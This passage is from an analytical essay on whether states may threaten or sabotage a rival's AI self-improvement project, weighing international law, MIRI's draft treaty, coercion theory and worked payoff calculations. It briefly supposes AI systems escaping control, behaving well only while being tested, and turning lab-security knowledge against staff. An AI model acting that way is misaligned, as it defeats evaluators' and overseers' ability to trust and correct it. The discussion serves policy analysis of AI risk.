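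The *Corfu Channel* case (1949) added a duty to warn. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. If B's government learned that an AI system had escaped from a company's data centre, the same reasoning would require it to warn other countries, even if doing so was embarrassing.

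Both cases were about harm that had already happened. In 2001 the International Law Commission drafted articles on activities that are lawful but hazardous, including those with only a small chance of disaster. Under these articles, B would have to license the recursion in advance, after assessing the risk to people abroad. If the risk was significant, B would have to notify the countries in danger, presumably all of them in the case of superintelligence, and wait up to six months for their replies. It would then have to consult any that objected and seek a fair balance of interests. If B didn't notify them, A could demand consultations and ask B to suspend the work for a reasonable time while they talked.

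A would not get a veto. If the talks failed, B could go ahead as long as it took A's interests into account. B could also withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its security, which would include much of what A most wanted to know. A six-month wait is also long in this industry, since it roughly equals the American lead over China in 2025.

The articles are not a treaty, and they may not cover AI at all, because they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". A pathogen designed by an escaped AI would cross a border physically, but the AI's thefts from foreign banks probably would not count.

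The International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change gives A more support. The Court said that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, that they must regulate private companies to do so, and that a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse delay. Because the climate concerns everybody, even a state that has suffered no special injury may hold another responsible for breaching the duty. This is the closest the law comes to the shared-hazard argument. However, the Court was interpreting environmental law, which is backed by decades of treaties and by scientific reports whose summaries governments had approved line by line. No treaties or reports of the same standing exist for loss of control.

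If the duty covers AI, B would break it by failing to assess the danger or notify its neighbours, and that would be the unlawful act A needs before it can take a countermeasure. A could then ask B to comply and, if B refused, respond with proportionate sabotage that involved no force. A's purpose would have to be to make B comply with its duties. Interrupting a training run until B produced an assessment might qualify, but ruining the project for good would be much harder to defend, because countermeasures should be reversible where possible.

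### When necessity excuses breaking a rule

A could instead admit that it broke the law and plead necessity. The Commission's articles on state responsibility allow this plea only if the act was the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that helped to create the peril cannot use the plea.

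The most attractive precedent for A is the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British waters. After salvage failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. No state protested, and the Commission later cited the episode as an example of necessity. Like A, Britain was dealing with a hazard that nobody had intended. But the oil was already reaching the beaches, and Britain bombed an empty wreck outside any state's territory.

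Hungary had less success with a plea of necessity. In 1989 it stopped work on a Danube dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but rejected the plea because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. The Court added that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable.

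That remark might help a government that was sure a recursion would end in disaster. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which explains the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Even that is less than certain and inevitable. A government that puts the risk at 5% or 10% is much further from that standard, however terrible the disaster would be, because the Court asked how certain the peril was and did not multiply its probability by its size.

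Necessity would not excuse a missile strike even if the peril were certain, because it cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart. The Commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms. Some lawyers have argued that a small and brief use of force might not amount to aggression, but destroying a data centre on another state's soil is unlikely to fit that exception. The plea is more realistic for cyber sabotage short of force. If A is running a similar project, though, B can reply that A helped to create the peril by racing. The states best able to sabotage a leading AI project are likely to be running one themselves, so they are badly placed to plead necessity.

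After the *Torrey Canyon* spill, a 1969 convention gave coastal states a right to act against foreign ships on the high seas that threatened serious oil pollution, so they would not have to rely on a legal excuse. They had to consult the ship's home state first unless the case was extremely urgent, and pay compensation if they did more than was reasonably necessary. The treaty proposals for atomic energy and AI would similarly authorize action against hazards inside other countries, which would require states to concede much more.

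### Baruch's punishment without a veto

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his country's plan for controlling atomic energy to a UN commission. An international authority would own or manage all the dangerous activities and license and inspect the rest. Its inspectors would supply the evidence of violations, such as building a bomb or running a dangerous plant without a licence. The Security Council would punish violators, and its permanent members would give up their veto in these cases only.

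Baruch wanted to punish states that broke "their solemn agreements", but a state that never signed would have broken no promise. He expected the authority to control the world's uranium and thorium, which would have left such a state little material for making bombs.

The Soviet Union saw the American plan as a trap. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme. It would also face punishment by a Council on which it was usually outvoted. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first, and refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

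Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report that Baruch's plan built on, thought the promise of punishment added nothing to a treaty and would probably ruin any chance of Soviet agreement. He had a point, because even if the Council could have voted to punish the Soviet Union without facing a veto, some country would still have had to fight it.

### Yudkowsky's air strikes and MIRI's articles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known proposal of this kind for AI in a March 2023 article for TIME magazine. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every AI chip sold and lower the permitted amount of computing power as algorithms improved. If intelligence reports showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of chips, the others should be willing to destroy it with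 an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

TIME later described this as a call for agreements that would let governments "destroy a rogue datacenter" if there were violations. The original went further by including countries outside the agreement, which would have nothing to violate. Yudkowsky included them because, he argued, a moratorium protects nobody if one of them ignores it. He did not say who would decide on a strike, and the evidence would be intelligence about chips, not proof of a dangerous training run. In a later addendum, he insisted that he was calling for law, and that people who want an effective treaty should admit that enforcing it may mean sanctions that starve families, or war. He is commendably frank about this, but he assumes that the law would apply to a country that had never accepted it.

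MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, fills in most of what the article left out. It measures training in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval, and new runs above 10^24 would be illegal. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A cluster of that size takes about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that speed, someone secretly training with a cluster just below the limit would have to stay hidden for nearly two years to reach 10^24.

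These limits simplify the evidence because A could point to undeclared chips or an oversized training run, without needing to know B's motives or calculate the odds of disaster. Members would learn about violations from chip registers, inspections, their own intelligence services and whistleblowers, to whom they would offer asylum. But the limits are low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A low limit is sensible as a safety margin, but breaching it would be weak grounds for an air strike. However, the draft also requires credible evidence that the work is aimed at superintelligence, and it requires any response to be necessary and proportionate.

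An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, but members would not need its approval before an attack. Any member with credible evidence could take the draft's Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying hardware. Except in an emergency, the member would first have to try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

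Protective Actions could target members and non-members alike. A state could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked later if it pursued superintelligence. According to MIRI's summary, members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to help with reasonable enforcement measures, or at least not obstruct them.

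In a post on countries that refuse to join, MIRI proposes that members try other measures before force. They would offer such a country supervised computing power and help with costs, and deny it advanced chips if it still refused. Only a few companies can make these chips or the machines that produce them, and the chips the country already owns will wear out. Members would also threaten to arrest researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work. Refusing to sell chips is the easiest part of the scheme to justify, because a government needs no authority over B to stop selling to it.

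Such an agreement may not work indefinitely. Rendall and colleagues question whether states could verify it or would accept the monitoring it required. Even if they did, better algorithms would probably make it possible in the long run to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. To prevent this, the draft bans research that makes training much more efficient, but according to its notes, a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape detection. If that happened, a coalition that had relied on controlling chips would have few options except force.

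### What could the middle powers do?

In 2025 the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture proposed that middle powers, which lack the means to compete seriously in the race, form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China. Their agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. On rough current figures, the European Union and India would together pass both thresholds.

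The members would agree in advance which AI research was too dangerous and what penalty each step would bring, so that no government had to decide alone whether to confront a superpower. Penalties would start with export controls and escalate to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. They would apply to any state that continued dangerous research outside an agreed verification system, whether or not it had signed the agreement. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, because the agreement would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack.

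The economic penalties are easier to defend, since a country may usually stop trading with another unless a treaty forbids it. The claim about self-defence is weaker, because states with a fifth of the world's population cannot decide for everyone else what counts as an armed attack. They would also have trouble getting evidence, because a superpower outside the agreement would not admit inspectors and most middle powers have modest intelligence services.

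Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If governments agreed about the danger, the superpowers might join such a treaty willingly. But a government that thinks the risk is small, or fears that its rival will win, can believe going ahead is in its interest.

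Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the proposal is honest about what it would take to influence the superpowers, and that this shows middle powers won't do it. The plan has no off-ramps, and any member could gain a lot by defecting. Washington could, for example, promise a wavering government cheap access to American AI while its neighbours bore the embargo's economic losses. Leicht accepts that countries important to the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks that using it would be economic suicide. His objection is mostly about feasibility. Middle powers are perhaps the least open to a charge of hypocrisy, because they can object to a dangerous project without running one themselves.

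### Does a treaty turn a threat into law enforcement?

Other states come close to having the right to enforce a limit when the target has signed an agreement accepting it. Suppose state B joined MIRI's agreement and then hid a large cluster. B would have accepted the limit, had a chance to explain itself, and agreed beforehand that other members might act. Consent is one of the few exceptions to the ban on force. The African Union's founding treaty relies on consent in a similar way, allowing the Union to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity.

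Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent to force years in advance, particularly if its government objects when the attack comes. A state may also go beyond what a treaty allows, as Turkey did in Cyprus. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey take action, separately if need be, with the "sole aim" of restoring the island's constitutional order. In July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, Turkey cited the treaty and invaded. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkey attacked again in August and occupied more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. MIRI's draft forbids permanent occupation and requires the attacker to stop once the danger is over, but the 1960 treaty also set a limit, and nobody was able to make Turkey respect it.

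If B has not signed, the treaty gives A very little legal help. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, members' Charter obligations also prevail over any other agreement. The members of an AI treaty can promise not to punish one another for attacking B, but they cannot waive B's right not to be attacked.

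MIRI's draft tries to get round this by asserting that the danger from superintelligence permits pre-emptive self-defence under Article 51. This is the drafters' own reading, and it is hard to reconcile with the usual requirement that an armed attack be under way or imminent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a similar text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, admits that its authors "are not well-versed in international law". MIRI's drafters also cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. But the legal authority for those sanctions came from the Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member, and not from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which North Korea had left.

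The UN Security Council could impose a limit on AI that binds all states, whichever treaties they have signed, as it did in 2004 when Resolution 1540 required them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could order a country to stop a recursion and authorise force if the country refused. If the dangerous data centre were in a small state with no powerful allies, other states could therefore enforce a limit lawfully without the host's agreement. But the United States and China are much more likely hosts, and each could veto the resolution.

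B's refusal to sign matters less morally than legally. A never consented to the risk from B's project either, and a man with a leaking chemical tank cannot dismiss a safety rule just because he didn't vote for it. A treaty among many states would make A's threat fairer, even though B didn't sign, because A would have accepted the same limit, other governments would have examined the evidence, and B would have had the chance to join on known terms.

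Wider international support would not make the threat much safer to carry out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists international legitimacy among the advantages of an agreed halt. It rates the risk of war as low under such a halt and high in a world where states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. These ratings are judgements, and the low one is plausible if all the major powers have joined. If China or the United States stays out, it faces a sabotage threat backed by more governments, and the danger of war returns. MIRI also acknowledges that members with their own chips might abandon the agreement and race if they doubted their ability to stop an outsider.

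### Would the strongest members police themselves?

Three weeks after its destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, Britain swept the Albanian waters there without Albania's permission, saying it needed to secure the evidence. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors, but ruled that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. It rejected Britain's claimed right of intervention, partly because such a right "would be reserved for the most powerful States".

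MIRI's draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one important way. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, but under the draft nobody could build superintelligence, and MIRI accepts that the United States would lose its technological lead. The two strongest members, the United States and China, would also monitor each other closely. Any training run above the lower threshold, anywhere in the coalition, including their own countries, would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.

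The other members would have much less control. The Council has to agree unanimously to a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Either could presumably block a finding that its own attack on a third country had been unnecessary. The two could amend the treaty together, while other members could only make recommendations. A member that objected could leave, but it would lose its large chip clusters and remain a possible target.

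The drafters reply that the arrangement reflects who holds power over AI, that a small Council can act quickly, and that it can admit new members. Unequal rules can also be worth having. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that between 15 and 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the treaty's five nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament in return for other countries giving up nuclear weapons, and many of those countries feel cheated.

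States outside the leading group would have more to complain about under a slowdown than under a ban. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a report that recommends a deal between all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of one year. That might well be safer than a race. But if the leading countries kept developing AI while using force to keep others out, they would be protecting their lead as well as everyone's safety, and outsiders could not easily tell which goal mattered more.

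It would be better if countries without frontier projects judged the evidence before any attack, except in an emergency. They would suffer from a real loss of control, and they have less to gain than A does from a false accusation against B. But the attack would probably still need American or Chinese weapons. If the dangerous project were American or Chinese, the judges could publish their finding and the other members could stop supplying chips, machines and materials, but they could not bomb the project without risking war with a nuclear power.

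## What does each justification change about the threat?

State A could plant the same malware in state B's data centres under either justification. But its complaint against B would depend on which one it used, so it would have to ask B for different things and would have different reasons to stop.

| | If A's complaint is aggression | If A's complaint is shared hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A lead that could let B dominate others | A method that could escape human control |
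| Projects covered | Rivals' | Rivals', allies' and A's own |
| What B must do | Share its power or give up its lead | Stop, and prove the work safe before resuming |
| Evidence | How far ahead B is and what it intends | How B runs the research and how good its safeguards are |
| Proportionate force | Enough to prevent subjection | Enough to interrupt the dangerous work without adding to the danger |
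| End of the threat | B can no longer dominate anyone | B has shown that it is in control |

Both arguments make an intelligence recursion an obvious place to draw the line, but for different reasons. If A fears domination, a recursion matters because it is the fastest route to a commanding lead. A would have as much reason to fear a lead that B built slowly, with people directing every experiment, and little reason to fear a recursion in a country with too few chips to overtake anyone. If A fears loss of control, it should leave the slow leader alone and worry about the recursion in the country with few chips, at least if that recursion could get far enough to produce something dangerous.

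Friendly relations also matter less if the danger is an accident. Many American allies have lived comfortably with American military superiority for decades and might not mind if AI increased it, but they would still have reason to fear an American system that nobody could control. A government that threatens B over an unsafe recursion would also have to object to one in a friendly country or at one of its own companies.

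The two demands would require B to give up different things. To end a monopoly, B would have to give other states a say over its models or accept a cap that let its rivals catch up. It could end a hazard while keeping its chips, staff and lead, and would lose mainly time.

A state that expects subjection could argue for attacking anything that sustains B's lead, including chip factories far from the laboratory. A state that expects an accident can justify attacking only the dangerous work. It also has to count the harm its attack would do to everyone, because it claims to act out of concern for everyone. In the developer and outsider example, a project with a 5% risk of losing control was worth 50 to the developer and minus 35.5 to each outsider. With ten outsiders, the total is minus 305. Suppose a missile strike would certainly stop the project but might start a nuclear war that would harm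 each of the eleven parties by 900. If the chance of war were above about 3%, the strike would do more harm on average than the project. A cyberattack with almost no risk of war would be much easier to justify.

If A makes its threat on safety grounds, the threat should end once B has shown that its system is under control, even if B is about to become the most powerful state in the world. A would find that very hard to accept. If A makes the threat to prevent domination, the threat might never end, because B could rebuild its lead whenever A stopped monitoring it.

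### Four projects

Suppose B's company has found a reliable way to control its AI, and B's government has put the system under an international body in which A has a vote. The project is then both safe and shared, so neither argument gives A grounds for a threat.

If the government keeps the same well-controlled AI to itself, A has reason to fear domination but not an accident. Good safeguards make matters worse for A, because B's generals can rely on the system. A would have to withdraw its threat if it had justified it only by the risk of an accident. It could maintain the threat if it had accused B of aggression, though by Walzer's test it would still need signs of hostile intent.

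In an unsafe but shared project, several governments might pool their computer chips, start recursive self-improvement at full speed and promise the results to everybody, including A. None of them would be trying to dominate anyone, but A's seat on the board would not protect it if the AI escaped. Sharing the benefits would not reduce this risk, though it might make A willing to accept a higher one.

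A secret national recursion with poor safeguards is unsafe and exclusive, so A can object on both grounds. That makes it the easiest of these projects to condemn, but also the hardest for B to fix, because B would have to both improve the safeguards and share the system.

Sharing can even make a project more dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, mentions that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. If B gave copies of its model to twenty governments, it would end its monopoly, but any of them could remove the safeguards. B would do better to keep the model and let other governments share in decisions about it.

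A balance of power has a similar drawback. If two projects are equally advanced, their owners might keep each other in check, which is what A wants if it fears domination. But a second project also adds to the risk that somebody loses control.

### Would B be safe if it complied?

B has a reason to give way only if doing so would make it safer. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of the warning "One more step and I shoot". The warning works only if the other person also understands that he won't be shot if he stops, because otherwise he has no reason to stop. Schelling adds that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do the forbidden thing, and to do it quickly. If B's leaders thought that A would sabotage them whatever they did, they would probably speed up the recursion.

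Some demands are easier to satisfy than others. Schelling observes that "Stop where you are" is simple, that "Go back" leaves open how far, and that "Cooperate" has no clear limit. An order to stop a recursion is about as simple as a demand can be. An order to share power is more like "Cooperate", because B would not know whether A would settle for access to B's models or go on to ask for half of B's computing power. Sharing power would also strengthen the state that had just threatened B and put it in a better position to make another demand.

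The second half of the hazard demand, that B prove its work safe, is also open-ended, because A could always ask for one more test. To make the assurance believable, A would have to say beforehand which tests it would accept and who would judge them.

*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to political scientist Reid Pauly's 2025 book on coercion, reports that American threats have succeeded between 18% and 31% of the time, depending on how scholars count. Pauly thinks people who study the failures pay too much attention to whether the threat was believable and too little to whether the promise not to carry it out if the target complied was believable. He describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more credible make its promise less so. Malware in B's data centres would convince B that A could carry out its threat, but B couldn't know whether A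 would leave the malware dormant.

Officials in B will know the stories of Iraq and Libya. In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein came to believe that sanctions on Iraq would continue whether or not he admitted weapons inspectors, so he saw little point in admitting them. Muammar Qaddafi had the same fear, but in 2003 the United States and Britain persuaded him that Libya could disarm safely, and eight years later their air forces helped overthrow him.

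Pauly also argues that a target might expect punishment even from a sincere threatener, because the threatener may have other quarrels with it and use the same penalty for all of them. In the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, the Obama administration addressed this by telling Iran that the talks concerned its nuclear programme and not its missiles or foreign policy. A could likewise promise not to use its malware in a dispute over trade or territory. The promise would be easier to believe if the United States had not left the deal in 2018 and bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

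Another state may also attack B after B has satisfied the state that threatened it. This is a particular problem for the hazard argument, since any country could object based on its own estimate of the risk. B might meet A's safety standard and then receive a threat from a government that thinks the risk is higher. An agreed standard would therefore protect B as well as its neighbours.

### How could B prove that it seeks no monopoly?

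Patell and Guest explain why a gesture of goodwill from B should not reassure A, even if it required a large sacrifice. They discuss promises not to use overwhelming power against other states, but the same problem applies to promises not to seek it. A state that planned to dominate the world would gladly make the sacrifice, because it would gain even more than an honest state from avoiding an attack until its AI was ready. Even if B's leaders were sincere, they might lose office or change their minds once they were able to dominate other states.

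Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements under which a state gets its money or property back only if it behaves. For example, B could keep a large share of its chips in a third country and use them remotely. If B threatened anyone, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. A could also infer something about B's present aims from this arrangement, since a government planning a secret bid for dominance would be unlikely to run it on chips that foreigners could switch off.

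Patell and Guest acknowledge that the arrangement has weaknesses. Property that seems valuable now might be trivial to a state with superintelligence, and such a state might be able to take the chips back by force. A would also have to be confident that B had no hidden data centres at home.

More ambitiously, B could take up Delaney's idea of an AI that would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Patell and Guest point out that nobody yet knows how to make a system refuse reliably, and that each system would have to pass the restriction on to its successors. If developers did learn how to make an AI's goals permanent, they might find it harder to correct a mistake in those goals later, so a measure that reassured A about domination could also make an accident more likely.

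But B only has to bring A's fear below the level at which A would risk a war, not remove every doubt. Patell and Guest argue that a state in A's position may be unsure whether superintelligence would confer such power, whether B would get there, and whether B would abuse it. Mazarr suggests that the United States show restraint in how it uses each new AI capability, which would at least give rivals a record to judge by before the stakes were highest. A new pledge is more credible if the government making it has a history of restraint than if it has used every advantage it ever had.

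### How could B prove that its system is under control?

B could let outside experts try to make the system misbehave, show them complete records of what its agents had done, and demonstrate that staff could shut everything down. OpenAI could not have provided complete records at the time of the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, since it did not know what its agents were doing.

Passing such tests would be useful evidence but not proof. A very capable system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. The experts would also be examining only one system, which in a recursion would soon design another. If each generation lasted a week, a successor might replace the system before the experts finished their report.

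A company can show how it works more easily than it can show what its AI will do. B could demonstrate that people approve each new generation, that outsiders have time to test it, and that no model can start training its successor without approval from someone free to refuse. But a company that worked this way would no longer be running recursion at full speed. So with present methods, demanding that B prove its recursion safe is close to demanding that B not run one. A should say so openly, because B might otherwise spend years trying to meet a standard that nobody could meet.

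If A fears an accident, both states want B's superintelligence to stay under control. B's own people would be among the victims, so its government has good reason to find out whether its safeguards work. If A's spies discovered a flaw in them, A should tell B. A state that feared domination would be more likely to keep the flaw secret for use in an attack. How A uses what it learns is therefore a fairly good sign of which danger it really cares about.

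### What can rivals see?

Until B shows A anything, A has to rely on its spies. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that they are likely to miss a great deal. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but better algorithms or more efficient use of data may matter as much, and satellites cannot detect these. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had built for much less than American companies were spending. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

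Arnold describes possible mistakes in both directions. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing ahead. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project and provoke retaliation. Or the analysts might overlook a new kind of model, and Washington might do nothing while China built superintelligence. The work is also spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. States would have a motive to understate their progress, since a project that looks backward is less likely to attract sabotage.

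Most of Arnold's examples concern whether a rival is getting ahead. Chips and data centres are at least rough evidence of that, but much poorer evidence of loss of control, because a building in which people direct the research looks the same from above as one in which AI systems do. To tell the difference, A would need a source inside the laboratory or an invitation from B. An invitation is conceivable if A wants only to check the safeguards, but Arnold notes that spying on a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its secrets to get there first. B would worry that the inspectors were passing what they learned to A's engineers.

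*Against racing to AGI* describes another possible mistake, in which A fires missiles at a data centre that it wrongly believes is training B's most advanced system. A could make this mistake because B had started hiding its work, perhaps for fear of such an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that deterrence depends on shared beliefs. B has to think that A regards the project as extremely dangerous or as a path to dominance, and that A is serious about stopping it. If B's scientists consider the risk of an accident negligible, they may see a safety warning as an excuse to hold their country back.

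Hendrycks and Khoja deny that a threat needs a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find the exact threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a vague threat can deter B from going too far, but it also leaves B unable to tell when it has done enough to be safe. Schelling accepted that a state might deliberately keep its enemy guessing, but a state that wants its enemy to know what will satisfy it must communicate that credibly.

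### Does stopping cost B as much as sabotage?

Rehman and colleagues object that B would lose its programme whether it gave in to A's threat or suffered the sabotage. This is a serious difficulty. Schelling holds, in his chapter *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that coercion can work only if complying is less bad for the target than the harm the threatener can cause.

The developer in the worked example gains 100 from success and loses 900 if its AI escapes control. At a 5% risk the project is worth 50 to it, while holding back is worth nothing. Let q be the probability that A sabotages the project before it succeeds or fails, and c the cost of the sabotage to the developer, over and above the loss of the project. The developer does better by trying if

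50(1 − q) − qc > 0.

If sabotage merely ends the project, c is zero, and trying is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain. To deter the attempt, A would have to impose some further loss, such as wrecked equipment, wasted salaries or public humiliation.

Suppose the chance of sabotage is 80% and sabotage brings a further loss of 10. Trying is still worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 10 = 2, so B goes ahead. If the loss rises to 20, trying is worth −6, and B stops. The two choices are equally good when the loss is 12.5. A fairly small change in what A can do, or in what B believes A can do, would therefore change B's decision.

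Evidence about the danger can have the same effect. If the developer comes to believe the risk of losing control is 10%, the project is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, so the developer expects to gain nothing from continuing, even without a threat. Evidence that persuades the developer only partly can still help. At a risk of 8%, the project is worth 20, and with the same 80% chance of sabotage, a further loss of more than 5 from sabotage would be enough to stop it. A good paper on why safeguards fail might therefore restrain B as much as a much more destructive cyberweapon would.

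A could not use evidence this way if its complaint were aggression. Convincing B's leaders that superintelligence would let them dominate the world might only make them more eager to build it. A would have to rely on the threat alone, or offer B something in return for restraint.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage threats could still push a determined rival towards less risky methods. This is a good reply if A is worried about accidents, since A wants a slower project under human supervision. But if A is worried about domination, it gains little when B takes a safer route to the same position.

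A might also wreck the project without trying to change B's mind. Schelling distinguishes this kind of brute force from coercion, so a government that plans to use it should not call it deterrence. Brute force depends on the enemy's strength, whatever the enemy wants. If A could reliably disable every attempt, B's lack of incentive to stop would not matter. But B would keep rebuilding and improving its defences, so A would have to keep attacking for as long as B kept trying.

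### Would A accept the same limit?

If A says that B must stop recursive self-improvement because it could endanger everybody, A has to stop its own. An American data centre that loses control of its AI is as dangerous to both Americans and Chinese as a Chinese one. A may say that its safeguards are better, and it may be right, but B would say the same about its own. A would have to let outsiders check its claim by the standards it wanted to apply to B.

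If state A accuses state B of aggression, A can still justify its own AI work to itself. It can say that it keeps up in AI only to preserve a balance, and that it will start a recursion only if B does. B can say the same about A. Each could then prepare a recursion without thinking itself the aggressor, although both would be making an accident more likely.

Stopping would also make A's threat more effective. Suppose that A keeps racing, and that its victory would cost B 90. Halting now leaves B at minus 90, since A will win. If B carries on, it has a 20% chance of escaping sabotage and an 80% chance of losing both the race and the cost of the sabotage, so at a 5% risk of losing control it does better by trying if

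0.2 × 50 − 0.8(90 + c) > −90.

B will now carry on unless it loses more than 35 from the sabotage, compared with 12.5 if A had stopped too. Even if A's scientists have convinced B that the risk is 10%, the threshold is 22.5, so A will have undone much of the effect of its own evidence.

*Against racing to AGI* does not count MAIM as a form of racing, because mutual deterrence would slow down both sides. That is true if each side can sabotage the other's project. If A could sabotage B's project but had made its own impossible to sabotage, only B would slow down. A could fix this by leaving its project vulnerable or by accepting inspectors, and B would have good reason to ask for one or the other before stopping its own project.

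A might be giving up less than it seems. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, presents the model by Roussel and colleagues for general readers. It argues that under some conditions a moratorium serves a state's own interest and is not a moral concession, but leaves open whether those conditions hold now. A government that believed its own warnings about loss of control would presumably think they do. If A refused to stop even when B offered to, B could reasonably conclude that A did not believe the warnings and wanted the lead for itself.

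### Could sabotage cause the accident?

The equipment that makes an AI laboratory's systems powerful and the equipment that keeps them under control may share a power supply, network and staff. An attack that cut the power might stop the AI, or it might knock out the monitoring while copies of the AI kept running elsewhere. Malware that altered the training data might leave a model as capable as before but less likely to follow instructions. A missile that killed the engineers on duty might leave nobody who knew how to shut the system down.

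In the example, B's project carries a 5% risk of losing control. Suppose A's sabotage stops the project four times out of five and otherwise leaves it running with damaged safeguards. The attack reduces the overall risk only if the risk in the damaged project stays below 25%, because a fifth of 25% is 5%. If the sabotage works only half the time, the limit is 10%, so an attack that doubled the risk when it failed would leave the world no safer, even before counting the risk of war. This calculation favors A by assuming that an attack which stops the project never causes an accident itself.

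Expecting an attack could lead B to make its project more dangerous. B could store copies of the model in several places so that one strike could not destroy them all, but it would have more copies to guard. It might shut out foreign researchers who could have spotted a fault. It might put AI systems in charge of its cyber defences, since people would react too slowly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that large projects may use many AIs to find and fix their own weaknesses, which could make them hard to sabotage. But AI systems that could defend a laboratory against A's hackers would know a lot about its security and might be able to use that knowledge against the laboratory's own staff.

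In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss the argument that deterrence could encourage governments to build AI that seeks power. A state under constant threat would want systems that could outwit its rivals, and might train those systems to gain advantages over people trying to stop them. But states would probably train AI to favour their own interests anyway, and deterrence might give researchers more time to learn how to control it. They conclude that the overall effect is unclear.

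If a state fears domination, damage to B's safeguards is an unfortunate side effect of an attack, and some officials might welcome the setback to B. But a state that claims to be preventing an accident would defeat its purpose by damaging them. It should therefore prefer sabotage that delays the work without touching the AI, such as holding up a shipment of chips, to sabotage that corrupts a model. It should also know enough about B's safeguards to avoid breaking them, which requires far more information than the data centre's location.

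A would run the least risk by acting before the recursion began, while people still directed the research and could cope with a power cut. But that is also when it would have the weakest evidence that the project was dangerous. If it waited until AI systems were running the laboratory, it would have better evidence, but the systems might by then be able to respond to the attack in ways that neither government had planned for.

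## Can one threat rest on both justifications?

A government that fears both domination and an accident may see no need to choose between the two justifications. State A can say that state B's project is intolerable because B's superintelligence would endanger A whether or not B kept control of it.

This argument is a constructive dilemma, which is a valid form, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, but the premises are much less certain than the argument's validity.

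### Cases that the dilemma leaves out

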